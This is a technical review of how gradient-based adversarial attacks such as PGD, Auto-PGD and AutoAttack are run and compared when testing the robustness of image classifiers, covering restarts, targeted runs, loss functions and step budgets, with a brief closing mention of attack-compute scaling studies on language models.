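Changing the standard network's vote is enough to fool the mixture, and standard networks are easy to fool. But PGD has no information about how to change that vote. Its steps are instead directed at lowering the robust network's confidence, which is much harder, and the attack may end up in a cycle. More steps of the same attack wouldn't help. The mixture is certain to be right only where the robust network is right and leads every other class by at least (1 − α)/α, where α is the robust network's weight. With α = 0.75 the lead has to be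 at least a third, and in this example it is 0.15.

The standard network in MixedNUTS supplies no gradient, and attack runs on MixedNUTS cycle early. This may also help explain the results for the adaptive-smoothing networks, since it would fit the idea that a standard network's gradients prevent cycles. The comparison is weak because MixedNUTS has no mixing network and was tested on a different dataset.

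### Checks on a flat curve

Pintor and colleagues designed six automatic checks for failed attacks. Three of them bear on a plateau:

- **Has the attack converged?** The check tracks the best loss so far and measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more, the attack needs more steps or a different step size.
- **Is there a gradient at all?** A gradient of zero, or an error in computing it, means that part of the model blocks the attack.
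- **Does the attack work without a limit?** With no cap on the perturbation, the attack could turn the image into one from another class, so adversarial examples certainly exist. If it still fails, it is stuck for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.

The first check can't distinguish a cycle from a peak. In the two-pixel example, the best loss stays constant once the run starts to alternate, so the check counts the attack as converged even though (8, 1) may have a higher loss. MixedNUTS would probably pass all three checks, because attack runs against it level off, its robust half supplies a nonzero gradient, and a large enough perturbation would fool that half too.

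Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of their checks finds a problem. The checks are most useful when one fails, because the tester then knows that the flat curve is weak evidence about the model and has some idea of what to change. When every check passes, an attack that works differently provides better evidence, as AutoAttack did on the CIFAR-100 networks.

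### Does plain PGD beat Auto-PGD?

Auto-PGD should have an advantage over a run that cycles, since it shortens its steps when progress stops. Doldo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that plain PGD is often the stronger attack. They gave Auto-PGD five runs of 100 steps, using AutoAttack's code and the cross-entropy loss. Plain PGD had one run of up to 500 steps, with cycle detection. The results were:

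| Network | Plain PGD | Auto-PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (85.21% clean) | 45.02% | 56.48% | +11.46 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (80.18% clean) | 40.30% | 51.01% | +10.71 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 48.41% | +0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 38.46% | −0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% | +7.33 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 70.09% | +11.04 |
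| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.61% | 58.38% | −1.23 |

A positive difference means plain PGD was stronger. The two attacks are about equally strong on three networks, and Auto-PGD is much weaker on the other four.

The figure for Carmon and colleagues' network conflicts with earlier results. Croce and Hein reported 61.74% for it after a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD, and 61.47% after five runs. They used the same loss and limit, and the full test set. Five runs gave Doldo and colleagues a much worse result than one run gave Croce and Hein, so bad luck with the random starts can't explain the gap of nearly eight points, or about 790 images.

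The two groups agree closely about plain PGD. With η = ε/4, Croce and Hein measured 61.86% accuracy under attack after five 100-step runs, and Doldo and colleagues measured 62.02%. Both report 89.69% accuracy on clean images. They were therefore almost certainly testing the same network in the same way, and the problem lies with Auto-PGD alone.

Another of Croce and Hein's results suggests that the 69.35% reflects a fault in the attack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered the network's accuracy further, to 66.63%. A gradient attack doing worse than a gradient-free one can be a sign of gradient masking, but plain PGD did not do worse than Square Attack on this network.

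Doldo and colleagues attribute Auto-PGD's weakness to newer architectures and a lack of tuning, but that can't be the reason here, because Croce and Hein tested this same network in 2020 with the constants they used for every other model. Architecture doesn't explain the XCiT-L12 results either, because Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than plain PGD on the CIFAR-100 version and 11 points weaker on the CIFAR-10 version. The choice of loss also seemed to matter little, since Doldo and colleagues tried the loss that Croce and Hein designed and saw only marginal differences.

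The four networks with large gaps have the highest clean accuracy on their datasets. This may help explain the gaps, or it may be a coincidence. RobustBench lists 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, which agrees with Croce and Hein. That doesn't settle the matter, because Croce and Hein helped create the leaderboard and it gives no separate result for Auto-PGD.

Doldo and colleagues make a better criticism of the original comparison between plain PGD and Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein gave plain PGD five runs of 100 steps, and some of those runs may have spent most of their steps in a cycle. A fairer comparison would start a new PGD run as soon as a cycle was detected. When Doldo and colleagues did this within a budget of 500 steps, accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.34 points on the five networks that cycled often. On Carmon and colleagues' network, accuracy was 61.92%, still above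 the 61.47% that Croce and Hein obtained with Auto-PGD.

The lower Auto-PGD figure also deserves more weight because the robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound on the true value. If Croce and Hein counted correctly, Auto-PGD can reduce this network's accuracy to 61.47%.

A replication would take little compute. A single 100-step run of AutoAttack's released code on the network, using cross-entropy, takes fewer than 900,000 forward and backward passes. If the result is close to 61.74%, the next step is to switch to Doldo and colleagues' set-up one change at a time, including how it scales the pixels and whether it passes on logits or probabilities.

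If the result is close to 69%, there would be at least 700 images on which plain PGD fools the classifier and Auto-PGD doesn't, and the tester should look at these. For each one, the tester can compare the loss at plain PGD's adversarial example with the highest loss that Auto-PGD recorded. If Auto-PGD's loss is lower, that would mean it searched badly. A recorded loss above 2.30 on an image that the software counts as robust would point to a bug, since a ten-class classifier can't classify an image correctly at that loss.

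## Whether restarts, targets or a different loss add more than further steps

A tester whose attack has stopped improving can extend the run, start again from a new random point, aim at one particular wrong class, or change the loss. All four require forward and backward passes, so the best choice is the one that breaks the most additional images for the same number of steps.

### What another run is worth

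Suppose that one run from a random point fools the classifier on a given image with probability $p$. The starting points are independent, so $R$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^R$$

If a single run succeeds with probability $p = 0.9$, two runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. For a 95% chance, a tester needs 29 runs if $p$ is 0.1 and 2,995 if it is 0.001.

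A test set contains images with very different values of $p$. In this made-up example, the classifier gets every clean image right, and the last four columns give the percentage of the whole test set that survives:

| Share of images | $p$ | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
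| 40% | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Robust accuracy | | 54.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 | 40.7 |

The first nine restarts lower accuracy by 9.4 points, and the last 900 lower it by 1.1. Checking whether the result changes when the number of runs doubles can therefore suggest too early that the attack has converged. Going from 100 runs to 200 changes the result by less than 0.2 points, or about two images in 1,000, although accuracy can still fall by 1.8 points.

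The formula holds only for individual images. The average of $p$ over this test set is 0.458, and using that average in the formula would give a predicted accuracy of 0.2% after ten runs instead of 44.8%.

By the same formula, doubling the length of a run beats adding a second run only if it raises the run's chance of success from $p$ to more than $2p-p^2$, for example from 0.1 to more than 0.19. Extra steps can't do this once a run has entered a cycle, so the tester should restart, but they may easily do it while the loss is still climbing. If $p$ is zero although an adversarial example exists, neither option helps, and the tester has to change the attack's target or loss.

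### Restarts on real networks

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The network kept 57.4% accuracy under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step one. Marius Mosbach then tested it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9% on 1,000 test images. The margin of error for that sample is about 3 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the restarts almost certainly lowered accuracy more than the 80 extra steps did. They also took a lot of computation, about 100,000 steps for each image the network still classified correctly.

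Targeted runs achieved most of that reduction with less computation. On the full test set, Croce and Hein measured 57.23% accuracy for the same network after one 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 57.00% after five. After nine 100-step runs, each aimed at a different wrong class, accuracy was 54.94%.

Another result that seems to favour restarts is probably due more to targets. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reported 52.81% for a CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein describe the attack behind this figure as PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, but Qin and colleagues used 20 random starts and included an attack with multiple targets. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so the 180 runs were probably 20 for each target.

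Five untargeted runs of Auto-PGD reduced this network's accuracy to about 55.5%, while nine targeted runs reduced it to 52.85%. The targeted attack used 900 steps per image, compared with 36,000 for the original result, and came within four images in 10,000 of that result. The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced accuracy to 52.84%.

Restarts can also weaken an attack when the total number of steps is small. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed an attack that normally takes a single run of 100 steps. In the supplement, they split the 100 steps into several runs and tested six robust networks. A single run lowered accuracy the most on all six. Two runs of 50 steps left accuracy 0.01 to 0.08 points higher, and five runs of 20 steps left it 0.23 to 0.46 points higher.

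Two runs gave results so close to those of one that 100 steps may be near the break-even point for this attack. With a larger budget, lengthening each run helps less, and restarts should eventually become the better use of the computation. Gowal and colleagues say it is unclear how best to divide a limited budget. Their rule of thumb is to tune the optimiser, loss and step size with a single run, then spend the remaining computation on restarts.

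### Why cross-entropy can leave an attack without a direction

Let $z_i$ be the logit for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability that the network derives from it, and $y$ the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0. All the factors in the formula are then close to zero, and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this wouldn't matter with exact arithmetic. But networks usually compute in single precision, which rounds numbers below about $10^{-45}$ to zero.

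If a two-class classifier's logits differ by 5, the wrong class has a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it lowers that probability to about $10^{-217}$. The computer rounds this to zero and rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack doesn't change the image, even with another thousand steps.

Croce and Hein saw this happen on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Nearly all the gradient entries were zero, and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger.

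Changing the step size made no difference. Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes each left accuracy at 78.94% after five runs of 100 steps. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. When very different step sizes give identical results, the images may hardly be moving.

The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids the vanishing factors because it uses the difference between two logits directly. It still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble. Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

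$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two classes have 7 and 2, the loss is −(12 − 7)/(12 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, or adding 1,000 to each, leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

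Croce and Hein compared step sizes on 43 networks. Under attack by Auto-PGD, the networks' average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered the average by about five points, while replacing a good fixed step size with Auto-PGD's schedule lowered it by less than one point.

A few networks account for most of that difference. DLR beat cross-entropy on 13 of 24 CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and lost on the other 11. It never lost by more than 2.2 points, but its largest win was by 85 points.

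That win came on a network by Pang and colleagues (2020) with 93.52% clean accuracy. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 89.48%, and five runs reduced it to 85.58%. The six fixed-step versions of PGD all ended between 85.67% and 86.23%. Five runs with DLR left 0.49%, and the targeted version of DLR left 0.00%. The Carlini–Wagner loss also brought accuracy below 0.2%, so the tester mainly needed to replace cross-entropy. Even the gradient-free Square Attack left only 35.82%, much less than the cross-entropy attacks.

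### Aiming at each wrong class

An untargeted attack can also fail by steering the input toward the wrong incorrect class. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier with one input and three classes. The attacker can change the input by any amount δ between −1 and 1. The first incorrect class trails the true class by 1 − 0.9δ, and the second trails it by 1 + 1.1δ. The classifier makes a mistake when either quantity falls below zero.

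The first wrong class can never overtake the correct one, because it still trails by 0.1 at δ = 1, but the second does at δ = −1. An untargeted attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss moves toward whichever wrong class is closer to overtaking the correct one. If it starts from a positive δ, it moves to 1 and stays there, and if it starts from a negative δ, it moves to −1 and succeeds. With random starts, $p$ is therefore 0.5, and two runs succeed 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed. In a more extreme example in the same paper, two untargeted runs succeed only 25% of the time.

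Gowal and colleagues call their version of this idea MultiTargeted. Each run raises $z_t - z_y$ for one target class $t$, and the next run moves to the next class. This PGD attack with a changing loss did slightly better than tuned PGD on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and slightly worse on their MNIST network.

Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, one targeted run per wrong class always finds the worst case if the allowed region is convex, as a box is. They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, two untargeted runs found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Robust networks are likely to have few wrong classes within reach, so untargeted attacks may be weakest on the networks where testers need them most. The proof doesn't extend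 to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues can construct cases where the untargeted attack is better.

Croce and Hein compared the two approaches on real networks. They gave the untargeted DLR attack five random starts and aimed the targeted attack at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. For the targeted version, they replaced $z_{(3)}$ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, because the original ratio would always be −1 when the target is the third-ranked class.

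Nine targets beat five restarts on 35 of the 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted attack won on six of nine networks and tied on one. The next table separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the targets:

| Network | Cross-entropy, 5 runs | DLR, 5 runs | DLR, 9 targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 85.58% | 0.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
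| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 78.94% | 44.50% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 67.77% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 57.00% | 56.96% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 55.45% | 55.46% | 52.85% | 52.84% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.40% | 89.75% | 90.57% | 88.50% |

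On the first three networks, most of the drop in accuracy came from changing the loss. On the next two, changing the loss had almost no effect, while adding targets lowered accuracy by two points or more. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, DLR lowered accuracy less than cross-entropy did, but adding targets made up the difference.

Nine targets take 900 steps and five restarts take 500, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But four more restarts would probably have changed little. On 25 CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, going from one cross-entropy run to five lowered accuracy by a median of 0.30 points. Going from five to nine should add less, because the formula for repeated runs has diminishing returns. The median advantage of nine targets over five restarts was 2.75 points on the 24 networks compared, far too much to come from the extra steps.

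### AutoAttack combines four searches

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

| Component | What it looks for | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | One chosen wrong class per run | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | The smallest change that reaches a chosen class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
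| Square Attack | Any wrong class, by random search without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 evaluations |

FAB uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true class and the target class as a flat surface. Croce and Hein found it effective on some models with gradient masking. They kept cross-entropy despite its failures because it did better than DLR on all nine randomised defences they tested. An attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the model's first mistake, which helps when new randomness could undo a narrow success.

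On all but one of 49 deterministic networks from published defences, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points on 13 of the networks and more than 30 points on eight. On the exception, Qin and colleagues' network, the results differed by 0.03 points.

The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable component. It came within 12 points of the best component on every network, while the other three each trailed by 59 to 89 points on their worst network. Combining attacks helps when several of them work, because they break different images. On one network by Kim and Wang, the best single component reduced accuracy to 35.41%, and all four together reduced it to 34.22%.

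AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples when only one of its component attacks works. On Xiao and colleagues' network, which has discontinuous outputs, accuracy was 20.44% under Square Attack alone and 18.50% under the full ensemble. Ten runs of Square Attack, each with twice as many evaluations, lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. More computation helped here, but only for the one attack that didn't depend on the network's broken gradients.

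### Starting points that differ in the network's output

Restarts add little if different starting points lead to the same mistakes. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that random starting points in the box can produce almost identical logits. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two such points was 0.38.

One method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, then starts the ordinary attack from there. This resembles choosing a random mixture of targets, since one draw might favour ships and trucks over cats and the next might do the opposite. The average distance between starting points rose to 6.41, compared with only 0.43 after two ordinary PGD steps.

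Tashiro and colleagues took the two extra steps out of each run's budget, so both attacks cost the same. With 20 runs each, they obtained these accuracies:

| Network | Random starts | Diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| Feature-denoising network, ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

Diversified starts probably helped less on CIFAR-10 than the 1.6-point gain over the baseline suggests, because that baseline was weak. It left the network with 46.06% accuracy after 20 runs, while ten ordinary 20-step runs in the CIFAR10 challenge left the same network with 45.21%. Compared with the challenge figure, diversified starts gained about 0.8 points, though with twice as many runs.

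Diversified runs are more impressive when compared with long attacks. On CIFAR-10, twenty of them with 20 steps each did slightly better than Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD, which used 450 times as many steps and left the model with 44.51% accuracy. With 20 runs of 150 steps, Tashiro and colleagues reduced accuracy to 44.00%, about the same as MultiTargeted, which used roughly 60 times as many steps.

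On MNIST, diversified starts hardly helped for the same amount of computation, and the best result, 88.13%, still took 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network has fewer non-linear transformations, so differences in the input carry over to the output more directly. The zero gradients in its first layer may also matter, because they stop the two extra steps from changing many pixels.

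### A better loss within 100 steps

Newer attacks are designed to get most of AutoAttack's strength from one short run. Xie and colleagues use the probability margin, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. They tested it on 29 leading networks from RobustBench and gave every untargeted attack 100 steps.

With cross-entropy, replacing PGD's schedule with Auto-PGD's lowered accuracy by an average of 0.15 points on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Keeping PGD's schedule but replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin loss lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. On the 11 ImageNet networks, the corresponding averages were 0.3 and 2.4 points. The probability margin loss beat cross-entropy, DLR and the Carlini–Wagner loss on all 29 networks under both schedules. DLR was weaker than cross-entropy on eight of the ImageNet networks under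 PGD, so DLR alone isn't a safe replacement.

The largest change was on an ImageNet mixture of networks that appears to be MixedNUTS. PGD with cross-entropy left 67.55% accuracy, almost exactly what Doldo and colleagues found with up to 1,000 steps. With the probability margin as the loss, 100 steps left 59.20%, and AutoAttack left 58.31%. Most of the model's apparent lead under PGD with cross-entropy therefore came from the choice of loss.

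The gradient of the probability margin explains why it works well:

$$\nabla_x (p_{\max} - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

The first term lowers the true class's probability, as an untargeted attack does. The second raises the probability of the leading wrong class, as a targeted attack does, and gains weight as that class becomes more likely. But if the network is overconfident, $p_{\max}$ is almost zero and the cross-entropy gradient has vanished, so both terms vanish. The probability margin would therefore probably fail on Atzmon and colleagues' network for the same reason that cross-entropy does, though the leaderboard networks don't test this.

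The complete method, the Probability Margin Attack, optimizes only one of the two probabilities for its first 25 steps and their difference for the other 75. In each stage, the step size η falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero. The attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks. Xie and colleagues timed both attacks on one ImageNet network and recorded 718 seconds for theirs and 22,328 for AutoAttack.

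Adding targeted Auto-PGD runs left every network with lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, in about a quarter of the running time. An ensemble of 17 attacks lowered accuracy further, but on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks its result was less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's. On the tenth, another mixture of networks, the gap was 0.99 points.

Switching between losses during a run works almost as well. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that no single loss was reliable on every model. Combining cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss in the same run lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points, and combining it with DLR lowered accuracy by 1.39. When Xie and colleagues tested an alternating attack with 100 steps, it came within 0.2 points of their own attack on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks.

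*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of cross-entropy with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 30.25% and the best wrong class 20.24%, so it classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the true class gets 34.74% and a wrong class gets 57.45%, so the network misclassifies the image even though the loss is lower, at 1.057. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours the first version.

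In the paper that introduces Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), PGD failed on 190 images against a ResNet-18 where an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss succeeded, even though PGD's average loss on those images was 0.105 higher. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190. SDM first lowers the true class's probability. In later stages, it raises the leading wrong class while pushing down lower-ranked classes one at a time.

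The next table gives accuracies for an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, converted from the paper's attack success rates:

| Attack | Total steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SDM | 10 | 43.13% |
| SDM | 20 | 41.66% |
| SDM | 50 | 41.35% |
| SDM | 500 | 41.21% |
| PGD, one run | 500 | 43.45% |
| Auto-PGD, ten runs of 50 steps | 500 | 42.72% |
| AutoAttack | Four attacks | 41.30% |

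Ten steps of SDM did better than 500 steps of PGD, and increasing SDM from 50 steps to 500 gained only 0.14 points. Tuning gives SDM some advantage, because Liu and colleagues chose its stage lengths using the same types of network and training methods as in this comparison. AutoAttack remained stronger on several other defences, by an average of 0.25 points over eight combinations of dataset and training method.

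The comparison with Auto-PGD is less informative. Liu and colleagues divided Auto-PGD's budget into five or ten runs but gave PGD one long run. With a total of ten steps, each Auto-PGD run had at most two, too few for its schedule to take effect. Its poor results at small budgets therefore don't show that its schedule is worse than a fixed step size.

### What an equal-budget comparison should hold fixed

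*AttackBench* (2024) makes the comparison fairer by limiting each attack to 2,000 queries per image and reporting forward passes, backward passes and running time separately. But it measures the smallest perturbation limit at which an attack succeeds. For attacks such as PGD, which need a limit set in advance, it divides the queries among ten search steps, leaving about 200 for each. This is useful for ranking complete attacks, but it doesn't separate the effects of restarts, targets and losses at one fixed ε.

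A test could separate them by allowing 900 steps per image and dividing them in four ways:

- one run of 900 steps
- nine runs of 100 steps from random points
- nine runs of 100 steps from diversified points, including the two steps that choose each point
- nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class

The tester would repeat all four with cross-entropy, DLR and the probability margin, using targeted forms where needed. Every run would use Auto-PGD's schedule, fitted to the run's length. On 10,000 images, the 12 combinations would take at most 108 million forward and backward passes per network, or six hours at 5,000 a second.

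The choice of networks matters as much as the budget. Atzmon and colleagues' network would show what happens when gradients vanish, Wang and Zhang's would represent defences with misleading gradients, and a recent RobustBench model would represent ordinary adversarial training. The test should also include an MNIST network, because targets did worse on MNIST. Repeating the test with 9,000 steps would show whether restarts become more effective than longer runs as the budget grows.

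The tester should also record which images each attack breaks. If two attacks disagree on 100 images, chance alone could easily put one 20 images ahead, which is 0.2 points on a test set of 10,000. Many differences between recent attacks are smaller than that. The advantage of nine targets over five restarts was usually more than ten times as large, so the tester should easily be able to see whether it remains when both attacks get the same number of steps.

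## Whether adversarial training raises the number of steps or moves the decision boundary

Adversarial training can make an attack fail in two ways. It can move the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, so far from an image that no adversarial example remains within ε. It can also leave adversarial examples within ε but reshape the loss so that gradients lead to them slowly or not at all. Running the attack longer doesn't help in the first case but may in the second, as it did against logit pairing. A short attack can give the same robust accuracy in both cases.

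### A linear example

In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so every PGD step pushes each pixel in its most damaging direction. Suppose ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, and the run starts from the original image. Each pixel then moves 2 brightness levels per step and reaches the limit of 8 after four steps.

If the boundary is 3 levels away, the answer changes once every pixel has moved 3 levels, so the attack succeeds on its second step. It succeeds on its fourth step if the boundary is 7 levels away, and never succeeds if the boundary is 9 levels away.

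A random start changes the counts a little. Each pixel begins at a random place in its range, so the average progress starts at zero, and pixels that begin near the correct edge soon reach it and stop. In a large image, the average progress is about 1.9 levels after one step, 3.5 after two, 6.0 after four and 7.5 after six.

| Distance to the boundary | Steps from the original image | Steps from a random start |
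|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 2 | 2 |
| 5 levels | 3 | 4 |
| 7 levels | 4 | 6 |
| 9 levels | never | never |

Moving the boundary farther from the image therefore adds a few steps, until the boundary is too far away and the attack fails. With these settings, no successful run on a linear classifier takes more than four steps from the original image or eight from a random start. If a run on a real network succeeds at step 200, the gradient must have changed direction along the way, because distance alone can't explain so many steps.

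Suppose that the boundary stays where it is, but at every step the gradient has the wrong sign for a random 40% of the pixels. If all pixels matter equally, a step gains 0.4 levels on average instead of 2, and less once pixels reach their limits. The attack then crosses a boundary 3 levels away after about 11 steps instead of 2. Its average progress settles at about 4.5 levels, so it never reaches a boundary at 5 or 7 levels, although both are inside the box. Poor gradients can therefore make an attack fail as well as slow it down, and a tester can't tell the images that survive for this reason from images that are truly safe.

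### How quickly fooled images fall

Doldo and colleagues counted how many steps PGD took on the images where it succeeded. The median was three on an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and also on 11 of their 12 robust networks. It was two on the remaining robust network.

The settings partly explain why adversarial training seems to add no steps in these figures. The runs started from the original image with η = ε/4, so four steps were enough to reach the edge of the box. Any linear classifier would also have a median between one and four steps, however robust it was.

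The averages are more informative because a few long runs can raise them. On the five ImageNet networks they were between 3.6 and 3.9 steps. The CIFAR networks varied more:

| Network | Images fooled | Median steps | Average steps | Images needing more than 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (85.21% clean) | 4,028 | 2 | 7.96 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (80.18% clean) | 3,996 | 3 | 7.54 | 8 |
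| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 2,703 | 3 | 2.95 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 3,183 | 3 | 3.23 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 2,768 | 3 | 4.77 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 3,268 | 3 | 4.52 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2,392 | 3 | 3.18 | 0 |

The last column comes from comparing the results with limits of 500 and 1,000 steps.

An average above four would be impossible on a linear classifier, so on at least four of these networks the attack fooled some images only after changing direction. Such images were rare. On the first network, successful runs took about 32,000 steps in total, at least 4,500 of them on the nine slowest images, so at most 280 of the 4,028 fooled images (7%) can have needed more than 100 steps. Doldo and colleagues also report that some images need thousands of steps. Under their limit of 1,000, those images would have been counted as robust.

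So when plain PGD succeeds against these networks, it usually does so almost at once. The figures don't cover the images on which it fails.

### Survivors have no step count

The average number of steps over fooled images can even drop when a network becomes more robust. Suppose four images lie 1, 3, 5 and 7 levels from the boundary of a linear classifier. With the settings above, the attack succeeds on them after one, two, three and four steps, an average of 2.5. If adversarial training triples the distances to 3, 9, 15 and 21 levels, the attack succeeds on the first image after two steps and never succeeds on the other three, so the average over fooled images drops to two.

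Including the images that survive the attack doesn't solve the problem, because their step count is the number of steps at which the tester stopped the attack. On the WideResNet-70-16, ordinary PGD used an average of 642 steps per correctly classified image. With cycle detection, it used an average of 25 and fooled exactly the same images.

A tester can plot the share of images that the classifier still gets right after each step, even if the attack hasn't succeeded on some of them by the last step. Medical researchers plot patient survival over time in the same way when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, because the plot doesn't require a date of death for everyone.

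Durgule recorded similar information for three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at limits of 0.1 and 0.2. For each network, Durgule ran PGD once on each of 3,000 correctly classified images, using 20 steps and ε = 0.1, and noted the step at which the image was first misclassified. The undefended network failed mostly after the first update. With adversarial training at 0.1, failures were spread over many steps, and with training at 0.2, a large group of images survived the whole attack.

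The undefended Fashion-MNIST network seems to fail in fewer steps than the ResNet-50, but the steps were much larger. A step of ε/4 is about 6 brightness levels in Durgule's attack and 1 level in the attack on the ResNet-50. Half of the images that PGD fooled on the ResNet-50 were misclassified after pixel changes of at most 3 levels, about half of one step on Fashion-MNIST. The random start, which shifts pixels by up to 25 levels before the first update, may also have caused some of the misclassifications after Durgule's first step.

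Durgule argues that the timing of failures separates the two robust networks better than their loss curves do. But the comparison again pairs timings from attacks at ε = 0.1 with accuracies at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of correctly classified images survived three runs on the first robust network and 89% on the second. Both timing plots should therefore show a large group of survivors at the last step, and the first network's scattered failures make up only about 15% of its correctly classified images.

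The contrast with the undefended network is much clearer. The attack succeeded immediately on nearly all of that network's images, but never succeeded on most images on the robust networks. A more distant boundary would produce this difference, but so could adversarial examples that the attack failed to find, and 20 steps on one small architecture can't rule them out.

Language model researchers have also begun to plot attack success against computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines how the balance changes when attackers and defenders both use more computation, with defenders using it for adversarial training, and warns that experiments with fixed budgets support only limited conclusions. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning for safety, not adversarial training. For two types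 of attack, the computation used per prompt by the time half the attempts had succeeded rose by 43% and 16%. For the third type, the success rate within ten attempts rose from 36% to 67%. In another family of models, the version after the first stage of fine-tuning was the hardest to attack, and two later stages reduced the computation attacks needed. Training can therefore make one attack harder and another easier, so a curve for a single attack doesn't measure how safe a model is.

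### Curvature after adversarial training

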